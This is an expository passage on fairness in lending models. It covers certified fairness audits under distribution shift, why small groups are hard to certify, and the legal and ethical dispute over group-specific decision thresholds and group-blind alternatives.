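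The audits in *From Fragile to Certified*, which search for the largest gap within a chosen distance of the old data, cover drift in a single group because all of the movement may occur in A. The audits formally hold each group's base rate fixed, but their guarantee for TPR, FPR and selection rates still holds after a base-rate, covariate or concept shift, provided that the relevant characteristics have moved no further than the auditor allowed. This is because TPR and FPR depend on what repayers and defaulters look like, not on how many there are, and selection rates don't involve outcomes.

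The audits don't cover PPV or the overall error rate, so the guarantee could still hold after A's concept shift.

Small groups are also hard to certify. In a simplified version of the calculation, the auditor takes the share of all people who are close enough to the threshold to cross it, divides it by the smaller group's share of the population, and adds the result to the current gap. If 1 per cent of people are that close, the auditor adds 4 points when the smaller group is a quarter of the population and 20 points when it is a twentieth.

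### The dispute over group-specific thresholds

TAP-GPPS needs each applicant's group as an input at the moment of decision, which may be unlawful. *From Fragile to Certified* cites the American employment statute Title VII and European data-protection law as reasons to keep group membership out of a model. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly barred different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment tests. Singh and colleagues assume in a footnote that treating groups differently is allowed. Asiaee and Aryan mention legal requirements as one reason to want demographic parity, but a law can favour equal results and still forbid using group membership to reach them.

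Some people would object to the base-rate repair even if the law allowed it. After the repair, the lender rejects 24 people in B who each have a 60 per cent chance of repaying, but approves everyone in A's middle band, who each have a 40 per cent chance. A rejected applicant in B could reasonably ask why the lender approved riskier borrowers.

Ignoring group membership can itself be inaccurate and unfair. For example, if a lender gives everyone in the middle band a score of 50 per cent, that score is too high for members of group A and too low for members of group B. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the same characteristics predict different outcomes in different groups, including group membership generally improves a model's predictions. In their census data, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public insurance enrolment for nearly every group, but helped much less with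 predictions of income.

This is a good argument for group-specific scores, but it doesn't support thresholds that equalise selection rates. With accurate scores and a shared cut-off of 50 per cent, the lender would reject A's middle band and approve B's, so the gap would grow. The argument also doesn't apply after a pure covariate shift if the groups' repayment rates in each band are the same.

Another reply is that a group-blind rule may not be able to achieve parity at a reasonable cost. After the base-rate shift, A has 24 more low-band applicants than B and 24 fewer high-band ones. Under any rule that uses only the band, the difference in approvals is

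24 × (share of the low band approved − share of the high band approved).

The lender can make this zero only by approving the low band as often as the high band, which defeats the purpose of scoring people. With more features, the lender would have more options, since it could give extra weight to strengths that are common in A. Taturyan and colleagues' models don't need a person's group as an input when making a decision, though training them requires it. Opponents of group-specific thresholds may see such a model as an indirect way of setting them.

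A lender can also use group data only for audits and apply any changes to all applicants, such as recording their rent payments. It might then approve more of the applicants in group A who would repay, without setting a separate threshold, but the groups' selection rates could still differ.
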